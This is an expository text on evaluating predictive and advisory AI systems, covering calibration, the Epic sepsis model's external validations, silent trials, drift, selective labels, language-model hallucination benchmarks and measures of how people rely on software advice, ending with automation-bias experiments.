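*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To test it, an evaluator groups the cases by the probability the system stated and counts the outcomes in each group. Suppose a lender does this with 4,000 old loans:

| Stated risk of default | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate |
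|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

The system ranks these borrowers well, since the default rate rises with every step in the score. But each stated probability is two and a half times the actual default rate. If the lender breaks even at a 10% risk and trusts these probabilities, it will refuse future applicants with a stated risk of 20%, though only 8% of them would default and lending to them would be profitable.

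AUC cannot reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 2.5 corrects the table without changing the AUC. This repair, called recalibration, requires data on local outcomes but no new model. Conversely, a system that gave every applicant the average risk of 7.5% would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for choosing between them.

Evaluators often summarise calibration as the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. In the table, this gap is 11 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues found a gap of 5 points for the Epic model, using the definition of sepsis it was trained to predict. That is large because only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, and a model that gave every visit a 2.9% risk would have had no gap. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but a score of 60 did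 not mean a 60% risk, and the PPV never rose above 50% even at the highest thresholds.

### Subgroups, silent trials and drift

Overall results can hide groups for whom a system works badly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the Epic model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, counting a score of 25 or more as an alert. The AUC was 0.86 for both men and women, but performance differed greatly by age. Among patients under 34, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases but hardly ever gave a false alarm (specificity 99%). Among patients over 69, it caught 67%, but about a third of those without sepsis also set off an alert.

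A doctor with a 25-year-old patient therefore has little reason to be reassured when no alert appears. The 35% is a rough figure because the youngest group included only 54 cases of sepsis, but the gap is too wide to ignore. A lower threshold for young patients would detect more cases but also produce more false alerts.

In both Boston studies, the software scored live patients every 15 minutes without showing staff the results. This kind of test, called a *silent trial*, runs the software on data as it really arrives, with late blood results and empty fields. Because staff don't see the advice, it can't change the outcomes that evaluators will use to judge it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found no formal guidelines for running one. Melissa McCradden leads a project to write some, and in the University of Adelaide's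 *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* she proposes making silent trials mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

A system that passes its tests can get worse later, which engineers call *drift*. This can happen when a laboratory replaces its machines, fraudsters learn which payments go through, or an enemy repaints its vehicles. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's earlier sepsis model dropped significantly over time.

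Dutta and colleagues recalculated the newer model's AUC every week for more than five months and found no drift. But frequent checks are reliable only if each one includes enough cases. If a model's true sensitivity is 60%, a hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month will measure it at 50% or less about one month in ten by chance.

Lenders also learn outcomes late. By the time a two-year loan ends, the lender has approved thousands more using scores from the same software. It can watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden change in applicants' recorded incomes, in the share of applications the software would approve, or in missed first payments. Any of these is a reason to check the predictions, though none proves that they have become worse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

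### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It used logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient. Epic built the model on data from three health organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

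*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if the patient met official surveillance criteria, or had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

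The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the sepsis cases with alerts were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could most obviously have helped, and they accounted for about one in 38 stays with alerts.

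Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported Epic's reply that the threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. Epic also objected that the analysis did not account for the tuning that should come before use. The low threshold can explain some of the false alerts but not the AUC, which covers every threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Tuning might have helped, and so might a different definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but called its definition, which used billing codes alone, imprecise.

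The timing of the predictions mattered as well. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and progressively removed the later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
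| Only before that and before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability probably came from doctors who had already recognised the illness. Researchers call this label leakage. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data may unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicions. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with fewer test results.

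The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the model's first version and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

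A weak predictor may still help if its alerts prompt staff to check patients sooner. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues describe another study, which compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They caution that this result could mislead because the study identified patients by billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which improves the survival rate even if no additional patients survive.

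In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. The company also adopted a newer international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Epic explains in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured against the moment doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so leakage seems to be a much smaller problem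 than before.

The results still varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts. At 60% sensitivity, the PPV was between 13% and 26%. The test also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria in the first hour without the blood count that the model requires.

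These figures count each visit once, but staff receive alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues calculated the results per prediction instead of per patient, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

The per-patient method overstates the model's performance partly because it uses different periods for different patients. It takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, so they had few chances to set off a false alarm. When the researchers silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed useful later alerts. They tested the model without local tuning. Dutta and colleagues' tuned version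 reached an AUC of 0.84 per prediction over the same eight-hour horizon, although the two teams calculated it differently.

When Patel and colleagues' review appeared, Epic told TechTarget that it covered mostly first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is a fair point about the software Epic now recommends, but in August 2025, by Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations still used the old sepsis model and 95 used the new one. It is still not known whether the new model saves lives, because the 2026 validations tested its predictions but not their effect on patients.

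### When nobody learns the truth

All of these tests depend on eventually learning the correct answer. Lenders often can't, because they never find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a default rate of 5%. If the lender had approved all 1,000, the rate could have been anywhere from 3%, if every refused applicant had repaid, to 43%, if none had. To judge whether officers should follow the software more often, the lender needs to know which was right when they disagreed, but it has no repayment record for applicants the software would have accepted and the officer refused.

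The software can also learn something false from the approved cases. Suppose officers approve applicants with poor scores only when they have seen something reassuring, such as a signed contract for a new job, and most of these borrowers repay. If the contracts never enter the data, applicants with poor scores will look fairly safe, and software trained on that data will recommend lending to those who have no contract.

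Lenders use several methods, called *reject inference*, to estimate what refused applicants would have done. The simplest is to assume that they would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. Another is to give more weight to approved applicants of a kind that officers usually refuse. If officers approved one in five such people, each approved one counts as five. Both methods fail if the officers relied on something that nobody recorded, such as the applicant's job contract. Weighting also cannot work for applicants whom the lender always refuses. Credit bureau records can show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, though those loans may have had different terms.

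The most convincing remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends $1,000 to each of 200 such people and 20% default without repaying anything, it loses $40,000 in principal but learns that the group's default rate is probably between 14% and 26%. A bank can often afford that loss, but a hospital can't randomly withhold treatment from patients it believes to be in danger.

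In medicine, effective treatment can make alert software look less accurate, because it prevents the outcome the software predicted. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert and 30 of them would deteriorate if left alone. If prompt treatment saves 20, only ten deteriorate, and a simple count gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10% instead of 30%.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to hospital records, requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant difference in the frequency of sepsis before and after the new model's introduction, which is somewhat reassuring. The definition also leaves out any patient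 whose sepsis nobody treated.

In a silent trial, the alerts can't influence doctors, but doctors still treat patients as usual, which hides some outcomes. *AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under a different decision rule. As with reweighting loans, this estimate can be wrong if the original decisions were made for unrecorded reasons. Reviewers who judge the records without seeing the scores can improve the outcome data. For testing whether the advice helps patients, a randomised trial avoids the problem of hidden outcomes because it compares all patients in a group with alerts to all patients in a group without them.

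After a military strike, it may be impossible to confirm who or what was hit. Investigators may never reach the site, and video from above may show a burnt vehicle without showing who was in it. If a force counts every strike without a complaint as correct, its system will appear most accurate where investigation is hardest. Suppose investigators reach 40 of 100 sites and confirm the target at 36. The software was right in between 36% and 96% of the strikes. Reporting 90%, the share confirmed among the investigated sites, assumes that the other 60 were similar.

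Choosing the sites to investigate at random would make that assumption much safer. The force can also run the software on a test range, with real targets, decoys and civilian vehicles in known positions. This measures sensitivity and specificity, but the PPV found there doesn't apply elsewhere because the range's designers chose the base rate. Sensitivity will also be lower in the field if the enemy hides vehicles in ways the designers did not think of.

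### Testing language models

A language model may answer "this is most likely pneumonia" where older software gave a probability. The reader can't tell whether "most likely" means 55% or 95%, and whether to order another test may depend on which it is. Asking the model for a percentage gets a more specific answer, but the model produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text. Until somebody has compared such numbers with local outcomes, as in the table of loans, the user can't know whether answers marked "90%" are right about 90% of the time.

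The answer may also change when a question is repeated, so evaluators should run each test case several times. Suppose a model is right in 80% of runs. If it is always right on 80% of the cases and always wrong on the rest, the user learns nothing by repeating a question. But if it has an 80% chance of being right on every case, and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five runs will be right 94% of the time. Agreement between runs is therefore useful only if tests have shown that wrong answers vary more than right ones. Changing the model version, instructions or settings can alter all of these results, so evaluators should test again after each change.

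Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests them on 6,000 factual questions in six fields and penalises wrong answers. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. On one version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, while the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort imply a rate of about 73%.

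A low rate alone does not make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B is a very small model and presumably declines most questions. The benchmark's main score also accounts for knowledge, since it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44.

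Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It therefore guessed at about 73% of the questions it did not get right, but because it knew so many answers, only about a quarter of those it committed to were wrong. These figures are relevant to calibration, since a well-calibrated model could decline whenever its chance of being right was low. They don't show that the model is well calibrated, because a model can decline at sensible moments and still state 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time.

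A hospital or bank can run a smaller version of this test on its own material. The test should include questions whose answers are not in the records, such as a question about a drug dose that nobody wrote down. The evaluators should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If the model also outputs probabilities, they can check those on the same questions.

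## How much reliance the advice deserves, and how to measure what it gets

Whether to act on a system's advice depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each possible mistake would do. An alert that is wrong six times in seven may still deserve a response every time, and an officer may be right not to fire on a target labelled "hostile" even if such labels are correct nine times in ten.

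### When a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability $p$. A false alarm means treating her when she is healthy, and its cost is how much worse off she is than if the doctor had left her alone. A miss means leaving her untreated when she is ill, and its cost is how much worse off she is than if the doctor had treated her. The expected cost of not treating is $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$, and the expected cost of treating is $(1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

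$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* covers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a cell sample to an expert or taking a tissue sample, which means treating a missed cancer as between 19 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

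The formula can also show how someone weighs the two errors, given the risk at which they would act. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008), a man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was 20% or more, but not below that. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Many people can say at what risk they would want the biopsy, though few could say directly how much worse one error is than the other.

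A lender that breaks even on loans with a 10% risk of default must lose nine times as much on a defaulter as it earns on a good borrower. In targeting, a false alarm is usually worse than a miss. An officer who considers destroying a civilian vehicle 99 times as bad as letting a hostile one pass should not attack unless the probability that the vehicle is hostile is at least 99%.

Take the alert software from the table of base rates, which gave 90 correct and 495 false alerts in 10,000 cases when 1% of patients had the condition. A patient with an alert has a 15% chance of being ill. That is enough to act on if the threshold is 5%, but not if it is 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* measures the difference with a quantity called net benefit, where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and false alerts, $n$ is the number of patients and $p_t$ is the threshold:

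$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction is how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so acting on every alert is worth as much as finding 64 sick patients with no false alarms. At 20% it is 1/4, and the result is minus 34, so staff would do better to ignore the alert. The same alert can therefore justify a quick bedside check but not antibiotics.

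The user's own knowledge matters as well. Suppose a nurse examines a patient the software has flagged and finds a reassuring sign that is four times as common in patients without the condition. If the software did not already take the sign into account, the odds of the condition fall from 90:495 to 22.5:495, a probability of 4.3%. Overriding the alert is then right even if the threshold for acting is 5%.

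A recommendation given without a probability can hide a threshold that doesn't suit the user. Software that reports "no disease" whenever the risk is below 50% treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. A doctor whose threshold is 5% should override that advice for a patient with a 10% risk, even though the advice is right for nine in ten such patients. An auditor who counted only right and wrong answers would record most of these overrides as errors. This reasoning assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated.

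### What the usual measures miss

Most measures of reliance treat all errors as equally serious, so they are easier to compare using an example that does the same. Suppose a user answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions alone and then sees the system's answers. Both are right in 700 cases, only the system in 150, only the user in 100, and neither in 50. In total, the system is right in 850 cases and the user's initial answers are right in 800.

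They disagree in 250 cases. In 150 of these, the clear disagreements, the system has complete and recent records, and it is right in 120. In the other 100, the unclear disagreements, some of its information is missing or old, and it is right in only 30.

The table shows how five policies for handling the disagreements would turn out on average. The last two columns are explained below.

| Policy when user and system disagree | Right decisions | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR |
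|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the system | 800 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Follow it at random in 80% of cases | 840 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Always follow it | 850 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow it in all clear cases and half of the unclear ones | 870 | 95% | 80% | 90% | 35% |
| Follow it only in clear cases | 890 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

*Agreement* is the share of final decisions that match the advice. It is easy to log but a poor measure of reliance, since a user who never reads the advice still agrees with this system 75% of the time. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) studied 330 clinicians who made more than 15,000 decisions with simulated advice. Agreement reached 81%, but how much the advice improved decisions varied greatly between specialties.

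*Switching* is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. For yes-or-no questions, it equals the reliance level. In Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini's *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), which draws on more than 300 medical professionals, clinicians switched in 28% of disagreements overall, with rates from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. The switching rate doesn't measure whether users were right to switch. Two policies in the table have the same 80% switching rate, but one results in 30 more correct decisions.

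When the answer is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the user moves towards the system's figure:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

A loan officer who first expects a loss of 4%, sees the software's forecast of 10% and settles on 7% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. (If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined.) Whether 0.5 is too low depends on how accurate the officer and the software are. Suppose the officer's errors have a variance of 4, the software's have a variance of 1, and the errors are independent. As with the two radars, the best weight for the software is 0.8, which gives the combined estimate an error variance of 0.8. A weight of 0.5 gives a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from simply adopting the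 software's figure.

The average weight can also mislead. An officer who adopts the forecast half of the time and ignores it the other half, without any pattern, has the same average weight, 0.5, as one who always moves halfway to the forecast. But the first officer's average squared error is 2.5, twice that of the second.

A *two-by-two table* separates right advice from wrong advice, and advice followed from advice rejected. These are the figures for two of the policies above:

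| Policy | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random in 80% of disagreements | 820 | 30 | 130 | 20 |
| Only in clear cases | 820 | 30 | 80 | 70 |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, three shares are enough to fill in this table: how often the system was right ($S$), how often the final decision was right ($F$) and how often the user agreed with the system ($A$). The share of all cases in which the user followed right advice is $(S+F+A-1)/2$, and subtraction gives the other cells. For the random policy that share is (0.85 + 0.84 + 0.95 − 1)/2 = 0.82, or 820 cases.

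Final accuracy alone would not show most of this. If a system is right 70% of the time, users who also end up right 70% of the time may have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice. At 40%, they would have rejected all of the wrong advice and nearly half of the right advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that users who can't tell right advice from wrong should not expect to beat a system that is right more than half of the time. If a system is 70% accurate, a user who follows all of its advice can expect to be right 70% of the time. A user who follows only 70% of the advice, to match the system's accuracy, and chooses at random which advice to reject can expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

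The two-by-two table does not show what the user would have done without the advice. Of the 820 cases of right advice followed, 700 were ones in which the user already had the right answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a first judgment and leave out all cases where it matches the advice. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

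- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): among cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the user switched.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): among cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user did not switch.

The ratios have to be read together, because switching more often raises the first, RAIR, and lowers the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern when explanations included examples of similar cases, so measuring only RAIR would have made the explanations look successful.

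A user who switches at random in 80% of disagreements has a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20%. The two add up to 100%, as they do for any other random rate, so only a sum above 100% is evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, the RAIR was 30% and the RSR 72%. Participants therefore switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two, although the paper takes the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With explanations that highlighted the words behind the software's answer, they switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a modest improvement.

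The experiment also used reviews chosen so that half of the advice was wrong, although the software was normally right 86% of the time. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Someone who couldn't spot the wrong advice would therefore have done best to ignore all of it, so the label "under-reliance" makes the low RAIR sound like more of a failing than it was.

Other researchers combine everything into one score. If most advice is right, such a score rises whenever people simply follow more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for "appropriate reliance" by 2 to 4 percentage points but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

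The score in *Calibrating Reliance* has a different problem. When clinician and system are both right, it counts a success only if the clinician's confidence rises, so the average score of 28% does not mean that clinicians misjudged the advice 72% of the time. If the user in the example followed the best policy but never changed her confidence, she would score 19%, which is below the 20% threshold at which Cabitza and colleagues suggest corrective measures.

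Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how much they relied on the software explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Judging a decision by what the user could know

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that it judges people with hindsight to count every acceptance of wrong advice and every rejection of right advice as a failure. In the example, the best policy still follows wrong advice 80 times and rejects right advice 30 times. Under the usual definitions, these are 110 failures of reliance, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

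The usual definitions can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The user who follows the system at random in 80% of disagreements gets 840 cases right, more than the 800 she would get alone but fewer than the system's 850. This suggests that she should follow it more. But 130 of her errors come from accepting wrong advice and only 30 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that she should follow it less.

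Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing what people achieve with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the same information. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the user's own answer and the system's answer, and knows how likely each is to be right in cases of that kind. Their framework has five quantities, which are easiest to follow with the numbers from the example:

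- The *reliance level*, $\gamma$, is 80% for the user who chooses at random.
- The *rational baseline*, $R_0$, is the better result of always following the system and always following the user. Here it is 850.
- The *rational benchmark*, $R$, is the best expected result from choosing case by case. Here it is 890, which comes from following the system only in clear cases, at a reliance level of 60%.
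- The *mis-reliant benchmark*, $R^m$, is the best expected result at the user's actual reliance level. To follow the system in 200 disagreements, the ideal decision-maker would choose all 150 clear ones and 50 unclear ones, and get 870 right.
- The *behavioural performance*, $B$, is what the user really achieves. Here it is 840.

The gap between 890 and 840 then splits into two parts. Guo and colleagues divide each by $R - R_0$, the most that case-by-case choice could add to the baseline, which is 40 cases here:

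$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} = \frac{20}{40} = 0.5 \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75$$

The user loses 20 cases by following the system too often and 30 by following it in the wrong cases. As shares of the possible gain over the baseline, the two losses add up to more than 1 because she does worse than the baseline. Measuring losses in results also avoids treating a reliance level as a problem when it hardly affects the results. If user and system were equally good in every kind of case, any reliance level from 0% to 100% would give the same result, and the reliance loss would be zero. If some errors are worse than others, the calculation can score each outcome by its consequences instead of counting right answers.

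The best reliance level for this user depends on whether she can learn to recognise unclear cases. If she can, it is 60%. If she can't, she does best to follow the system every time, because each extra disagreement in which she follows it improves her expected result. Telling her that she over-relies, without telling her which cases to doubt, could easily make her results worse. If she cut her reliance level from 80% to 60% but still chose at random when to follow the system, her right decisions would fall from 840 to 830.

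Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, which also used hotel reviews, the software was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their answers would hardly have improved on it. No explanation could therefore have made people and software together much better than the software alone. A hospital or lender should compare the benchmark with the baseline before paying staff to review advice. If the benchmark is barely higher, the review needs another justification, such as catching rare failures that the test cases didn't include.

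Another experiment used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with software about as accurate as the participants. Participants followed the software more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and the original researchers suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations had not helped. The reanalysis found that following the software too often hurt participants' performance very little, and that misjudging which of its answers to accept hurt it far more. A general warning to be more sceptical would therefore have done little good, but cues about which answers to doubt might have helped.

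The benchmark is hard to estimate. If every case is unique, as with written texts, calculating the best choice for each one from its recorded outcome uses hindsight again. In the example, this method would get all 250 disagreements right and set the benchmark at 950 instead of 890. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one that grouped similar cases. An auditor should also group similar cases, defining groups such as "clear" and "unclear" before looking at the outcomes, and check the resulting policy on new cases.

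The framework also assumes that the user picks either their own answer or the software's. It doesn't cover a doctor who rejects both diagnoses and thinks of another, or an officer who settles on a figure between his own and the software's.

### Evidence from novices

Most published figures on reliance come from people who don't make such decisions for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on advice appropriately. Twenty used lay people or online crowd workers. In seven of the 22, the researchers simulated the software's advice. Participants usually did tasks with fixed right answers in a single session, so the studies provide little evidence about how reliance develops over months of use.

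Novices seldom have useful information that the software lacks, so they have few good reasons to override it. An experienced nurse or loan officer may have many such reasons, and also has more to lose from a mistake. How much crowd workers rely on the software is therefore a poor predictor of how much hospital staff will.

The studies also count over-reliance differently. Ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only cases where the user was right at first. For the best policy in the example, the count is 80 by the first method and 30 by the second, because the user was already wrong in the other 50 cases. Readers have to check which method each study used before comparing published rates.

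### Auditing reliance in live work

An organisation that wants to know how its own staff use a system has to measure that use, and the most informative record is the user's judgment before the advice appears. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis recorded this judgment, but everyday software seldom does. The main drawback is the time it takes. If each entry takes 30 seconds, 1,000 entries take about eight hours. With as many disagreements as in the example, that would be enough to measure a reliance level of 80% to within about five percentage points.

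Asking for a first judgment can change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become less willing to change an answer once they have given it. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the software's answer straight away. An audit that asks for a first judgment could therefore make everyday reliance look better than it is. Hurried staff may also click any answer to get to the advice, which will look like frequent switching.

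One remedy is to ask for first judgments in a random tenth of cases. The auditor can then compare how often final decisions match the advice in those cases and in the others. If the rates differ clearly, recording first judgments is affecting decisions. The auditor may have to leave out emergencies, but then the results don't apply to them, and people may rely on the software quite differently in an emergency.

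Override logs take less work to collect, because the software usually records the advice and the final decision already. The organisation has to add the outcome, and ideally a brief reason for each override. If all mistakes are equally serious, overriding yes-or-no advice improves results only when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, the best policy produces 100 overrides, of which 70 are right. The random policy produces 50, of which only 20 are right, so the user would have done better to follow the advice every time.

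Even so, 50 overrides are too few for a firm conclusion. With 20 of them right, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%. A high success rate can also be misleading. A user who overrides the system twice a year and is right both times has a perfect record, but may have accepted dozens of the system's mistakes that she could have caught.

A log of overrides does not show why users followed the advice in other cases. They may have checked the case and agreed, or clicked "accept" without reading it. Outcomes are often missing as well. A lender never learns how refused applicants would have repaid, so its audit would judge officers only on overrides that granted a loan.

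When real outcomes are missing, an auditor can insert test cases whose right answers are already known. Airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could add old cases with confirmed diagnoses, attach deliberately wrong advice to some of them, and measure how often staff notice. This is the most direct way to find out whether people still check the advice, but it requires realistic cases and takes staff time away from real ones.

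An auditor needs about 100 responses to wrong advice to estimate, within ten percentage points, how often staff accept it. If one case in 200 is a test with wrong advice, collecting those responses takes 20,000 cases. More frequent tests would give an answer sooner, but they would also lead staff to think the software is less reliable than it is, and staff might start rejecting good advice. If half the advice in a test is wrong, the results also need reweighting to match the mix of right and wrong advice in real work before they can be used to estimate overall accuracy.

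Staff may recognise test cases if the details look artificial, and then take more care than usual. They will also catch absurdly wrong advice more often than the plausible errors real software makes, so the best source of wrong advice for test cases is the system's own past mistakes. Staff should know that test cases exist, but not when to expect them. The software must tell the user that a case was a test as soon as they have decided, before anyone orders a drug for a fictitious patient or fires at a fictitious aircraft.

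## Why users follow bad advice and reject good advice

A user who acts on wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and believed the software anyway. Psychologists have studied this mostly with students at simulated instrument panels, where researchers can make the software fail on purpose and count how many students notice.

### Errors of omission and commission

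Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computerized monitoring aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions at another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

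An *error of omission* is a failure to respond to a problem because the system did not report it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while those without it missed 0.18. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

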